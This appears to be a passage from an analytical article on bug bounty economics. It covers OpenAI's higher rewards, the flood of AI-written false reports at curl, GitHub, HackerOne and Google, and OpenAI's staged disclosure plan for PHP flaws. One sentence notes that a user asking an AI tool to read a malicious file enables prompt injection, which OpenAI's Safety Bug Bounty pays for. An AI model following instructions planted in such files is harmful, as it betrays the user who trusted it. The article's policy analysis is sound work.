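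Short campaigns also favor people who can set aside other work immediately and those with automated tools ready to run. Wang and colleagues note that a serious flaw can take months to find. A campaign of a few weeks will mostly reward flaws that researchers can find in that time. It will also send many researchers to the same feature at once, which makes duplicate reports more likely. Somebody who notices a flaw just before a campaign has a reason to delay reporting it. OpenAI could avoid some of this by running occasional campaigns on old features, or by paying the bonus on flaws reported shortly before a campaign begins.

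In the HackerOne model, defenders also get more for their money by paying for tools that discover vulnerabilities than by paying for the vulnerabilities alone. Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer, told eWEEK that bounties by themselves were not the most efficient way to use up attackers' supply of flaws, and in the model they mainly removed the easy ones. Google pays for tools on a small scale through its bonus for new Chrome fuzzers, but none of OpenAI's three multipliers rewards a researcher for handing over the tool that found a flaw, which OpenAI could run on every new version of its products.

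## AI-written reports and the cost of checking them

Higher rewards also attract worthless reports. AI has made these so easy to write that several bounty programs cut or stopped their payments in 2026, the same year OpenAI raised its own. OpenAI can probably manage to reject false reports, but the real flaws people find with AI may be a bigger burden, because somebody has to fix each one.

### When a bad report is worth sending

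Anyone can now ask an AI model to find a flaw in a product and send the answer to the company without checking it. The company usually cannot tell from the text whether the flaw exists, so somebody has to investigate.

Checking an AI-written report can take a long time. In May 2025 the developers of curl, the data-transfer tool, received a report of a "novel exploit" with a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. Brockmeier (2026) writes in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the function blamed in the report did not exist in curl and the debugger output was fake. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said he had wasted "far too much time" on it.

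The sender does not pay for that time. What matters to the sender is:

**expected gain = probability of acceptance × reward − cost**

Suppose a careless sender spends $10 on each report, including the AI model and a few minutes of work, and one report in 200 is real. A careful researcher spends $600 worth of time on each report and succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows what each can expect to gain when the reward rises from $1,500 to $6,000. The lower figure is the midpoint of OpenAI's 2023 range for a high-severity finding.

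| Sender | Cost | Chance of acceptance | Gain at $1,500 | Gain at $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | $10 | 0.5% | –$2.50 | $20 |
| Careless, with cheaper AI | $2 | 0.5% | $5.50 | $28 |
| Careful | $600 | 60% | $300 | $3,000 |

Raising the reward fourfold, from $1,500 to $6,000, turns the careless sender's small loss into a profit. A sender who spends $10 per report now breaks even if one in 600 succeeds, instead of one in 150. The careful researcher gains far more per report but cannot write hundreds of them.

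If each check takes an hour and costs $60, each real flaw reported by careless senders costs the company $12,000 in checking, twice the reward.

Cheaper AI can have the same effect as a higher reward, as the second row shows. This helps explain why programs that had not raised their rewards also received many bad reports. Some senders also overestimate their chances of earning a reward. Stenberg thinks many people sincerely believe that ChatGPT will find a security problem if they ask it to. A small change in the reward is unlikely to stop them.

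The formula also gives senders a reason to exaggerate. Curl paid $500 for low-severity flaws and up to $10,000 for critical ones, and Stenberg said this was why "every report is labeled critical".

### Curl's reports got better, and its workload grew

Curl received mostly false reports in 2025 and far more real flaws in 2026. Stenberg has published figures for both periods.

| Period | Reports | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
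|---|---|---|
| Before AI-written reports | – | About 1 in 6 |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Early 2026 | 20 in the first weeks of January | 1 in 20 or 30 |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | – |

Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 20% of the reports in mid-2025 were obvious "AI slop", meaning careless AI-written text. He suspected AI in many of the other bad reports but could not prove it. By January 2026, the project had received seven submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

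Stenberg first tried to discourage the slop while keeping the rewards. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little.

Curl ended its rewards at the end of January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that the project resumed taking reports through HackerOne about a month later, still without paying for them.

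Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop had gone by April. Almost every report still involved AI, but most were now of very high quality. Stenberg's early data in February suggested that ending the rewards had made little difference. Curl had also twice changed how it received reports, and AI models had improved. Any of these three changes could have improved the reports.

The improvement did not reduce the work. Two reports a week, of which 5% are real, come to about one real flaw every ten weeks. In the week to 11 April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. At that rate, curl would have to fix about ten times as many vulnerabilities as before and reject about six reports a week instead of two. The new reports are also longer and more detailed. Many are useful but describe ordinary bugs or unclear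 documentation rather than security flaws.

Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, relates that in May Stenberg said the team was under pressure it had never experienced before, and that his wife had become concerned about his hours. In an informal poll, developers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

The curl project received more reports of real flaws than ever while paying nothing for them, which counts against the case for higher rewards. But anyone can download curl's code and give it to an AI model. Most of ChatGPT's code is private, so finding a flaw takes more work, and fewer people are likely to do it for free.

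HackerOne's own figures are less dramatic. It reported that submissions to its platform rose 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share describing real vulnerabilities stayed at 25%, so real and false reports grew at the same rate. For every 100 reports a year earlier, its customers would have received 176, with 44 real flaws to fix instead of 25 and 132 reports to reject instead of 75.

Duplicate reports add to the work of checking. Stenberg noticed that curl now easily gets very detailed duplicates, which he takes as a sign of AI. OpenAI's Defense Factory also produced many duplicates. Duplicates are still somewhat informative, because if two people found a flaw independently, an attacker could probably find it too.

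### GitHub pays strangers less and regulars more

GitHub first asked for better reports, and by mid-May 2026 it required a working proof of concept that demonstrated real harm. It treated a report as incomplete if it said only that a flaw "could lead to" something. GitHub said AI was welcome as long as a person had checked the result. It also began sending branded merchandise instead of money for issues that led to a fix but posed no significant risk.

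GitHub also declined to treat many prompt injections as security flaws. If a user asks an AI tool to read a malicious file, GitHub considers the user to have chosen to trust it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for some attacks of this kind, so a finding that earns nothing from GitHub could earn thousands of dollars from OpenAI.

The queue kept growing, and in July GitHub (2026) split the program into a public one, open to anyone, and a permanent private one called VIP, open by invitation. Researchers qualify for VIP by reaching any one of the totals in the last column.

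| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub's new rates, which apply to reports submitted from 27 July, cut public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub also replaced its ranges with fixed amounts because the ranges had created uncertainty for researchers and extra work for its staff, but it can still add a bonus for outstanding work. VIP researchers get more money, faster answers and closer contact with GitHub's engineers.

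The public program also now requires a minimum Signal, a score that HackerOne calculates from a researcher's past reports. People who have not reached it can submit up to four reports while they build a record. For the careless sender in the earlier example, four attempts give about a 2% chance of a single success. Someone can get around the limit by opening another account, as curl's banned reporters did, but that adds time to each attempt.

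This arrangement is hard on talented newcomers. Someone whose first two findings are high-severity earns $10,000 for them, while a VIP researcher would earn $40,000. At OpenAI, a newcomer misses only the loyalty bonus of up to 15%. GitHub may lose some good researchers as a result.

### Programs that stopped paying

HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026 for a different reason. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI was helping people find flaws faster and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Since 2013 the program had used pooled donations to reward people who found flaws in open-source software, and in recent years it gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project that fixed the flaw.

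False reports alone cannot explain this decision. The program paid only after a project had confirmed a flaw, fixed it and published the details, so a made-up flaw could not earn anything. Its problem was that it mostly paid people to find flaws, even though fixes had become scarcer. HackerOne said it was looking for a structure that would lead to more lasting fixes.

The pause also affected other projects, including Node.js, which makes widely used software for running JavaScript on servers. Node.js had relied on the Internet Bug Bounty for its rewards since 2016. Its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says the volunteer project has no budget to replace that funding. The project still accepts reports but cannot pay for them.

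Google gave a reason closer to curl's when it stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source program in October. Invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Keverenge reports that the company had already warned in March about made-up bugs and low-impact issues. Despite its money, Google evidently found it easier to close the program temporarily than to hire enough people to read every submission.

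### Whether OpenAI's bonuses keep bad reports out

OpenAI's bonuses for good reports do little to deter bad ones. A false report earns nothing, so the 15% quality bonus makes no difference to the careless sender in the example, who would still notice that the base bounty had quadrupled. The loyalty bonus does not deter this person either, because they never expected to build the good record it rewards.

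GitHub requires a working proof of concept, which lowers the chance that a careless report succeeds, while OpenAI pays extra for a reliable one. The practical difference may be small, since Bugcrowd's engineers have to reproduce a flaw before they pass it on to OpenAI. But without a requirement, they spend time on reports that GitHub could reject at once as incomplete. Even with a requirement, somebody still has to run the demonstration, because evidence can be faked, as the debugger output in the curl case was.

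Pogorelec describes no rule about AI-written reports and no limit on submissions among OpenAI's November changes. A ban on AI would be strange for OpenAI, whose model helped XBOW win Google's record Chrome bounty, and curl found such rules almost impossible to enforce. A rule like GitHub's, which makes researchers responsible for checking AI output, would be more sensible.

OpenAI could also charge for bad reports. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested a $10 fee, with a $20 payment for every report that proved real. With that fee and a $6,000 reward, the careless sender in the example would still come out about $10 ahead. A $50 deposit, returned for valid reports, would turn the sender's $20 gain into a loss of about $30, while the careful researcher would lose $20 on average out of an expected $3,000. But a deposit might put off students and people who come across a flaw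 by accident. OpenAI would also have to return deposits for honest duplicates, so that researchers don't lose money when someone else reports the same flaw first.

OpenAI may be able to manage without such measures. It rewarded 208 findings in the year to spring 2026. If 5% of reports were good enough to earn a reward, as at curl in 2025, it would have received about 4,160 reports. At HackerOne's 25%, it would have received about 830. Checking 4,160 reports at an hour each would take two people working full time for a year. Checking either number would exhaust volunteers, but OpenAI could afford it, particularly as Bugcrowd does the first checks. Checking several times as many would still cost little compared with one run like OpenAI's search of Linux.

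Companies can also use AI to check reports. HackerOne has introduced "agentic validation capabilities" to help its customers handle large numbers of AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. OpenAI's agents already try to reproduce the flaws they find, and could do the same with outside reports. An automated check might reject a real flaw that appears only in the live service, so a person should probably look at any serious report before OpenAI rejects it.

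### Two weeks to an exploit, two months to a fix

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a plan for handling critical flaws in other people's software. Most of the plan covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. It grew out of two vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP that could let an attacker run code on a website's server. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP.

In August, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of two PHP flaws. It was working through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its cyber models. Another firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI turned a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the response took about two months.

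The partners tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, but the process broke down at the end (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out, and companies around the world then rushed to install them.

Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages of OpenAI's plan:

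1. The software's maintainers confirm the flaw with researchers and technical partners, then build and test a fix. They also use the strongest AI models to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, or a distributor might adapt the fix to an older version.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included the White House and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.
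4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers inform more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

The maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early by considering whether an organization protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Some participants receive only signs of an attack to look for in their records, while others receive a working exploit. If the flaw leaks or attackers start using it, the group reconsiders the timetable.

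Each stage of the plan lets more people prepare but also gives more people something to leak. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and it has asked others how long the secrecy should last. It has also asked how to repair old versions that no longer get updates, and whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch their own systems when they can no longer log in to them.

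Only the first stage involves checking the discovery, and even there much of the work is repair. If OpenAI is right that findings like these will "increase sharply in the coming months", the capacity of the people who write, test and install patches will limit how much the discoveries improve security. A bounty does not pay those people, though the Internet Bug Bounty did give projects a fifth of each reward.

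A small increase in reports can overload a team that is already busy. Suppose a team can fix ten flaws a month and receives eight. If higher rewards bring in 32% more, the upper estimate from the HackerOne data, it receives about 10.6 a month, and its backlog grows until it hires more people or works faster. The team can limit the harm by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. OpenAI's decision to concentrate the reward increase on medium, high and critical findings makes sense for the same reason.

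OpenAI has an easier task with ChatGPT than PHP's maintainers had with PHP, because it can install fixes on its own servers, though some patches have been slow to reach every system even there. The quality bonus may help a little with repairs, since an engineer can use a reliable proof of concept to test a fix as well as to confirm the flaw. None of the three bonuses specifically rewards supplying a working patch.
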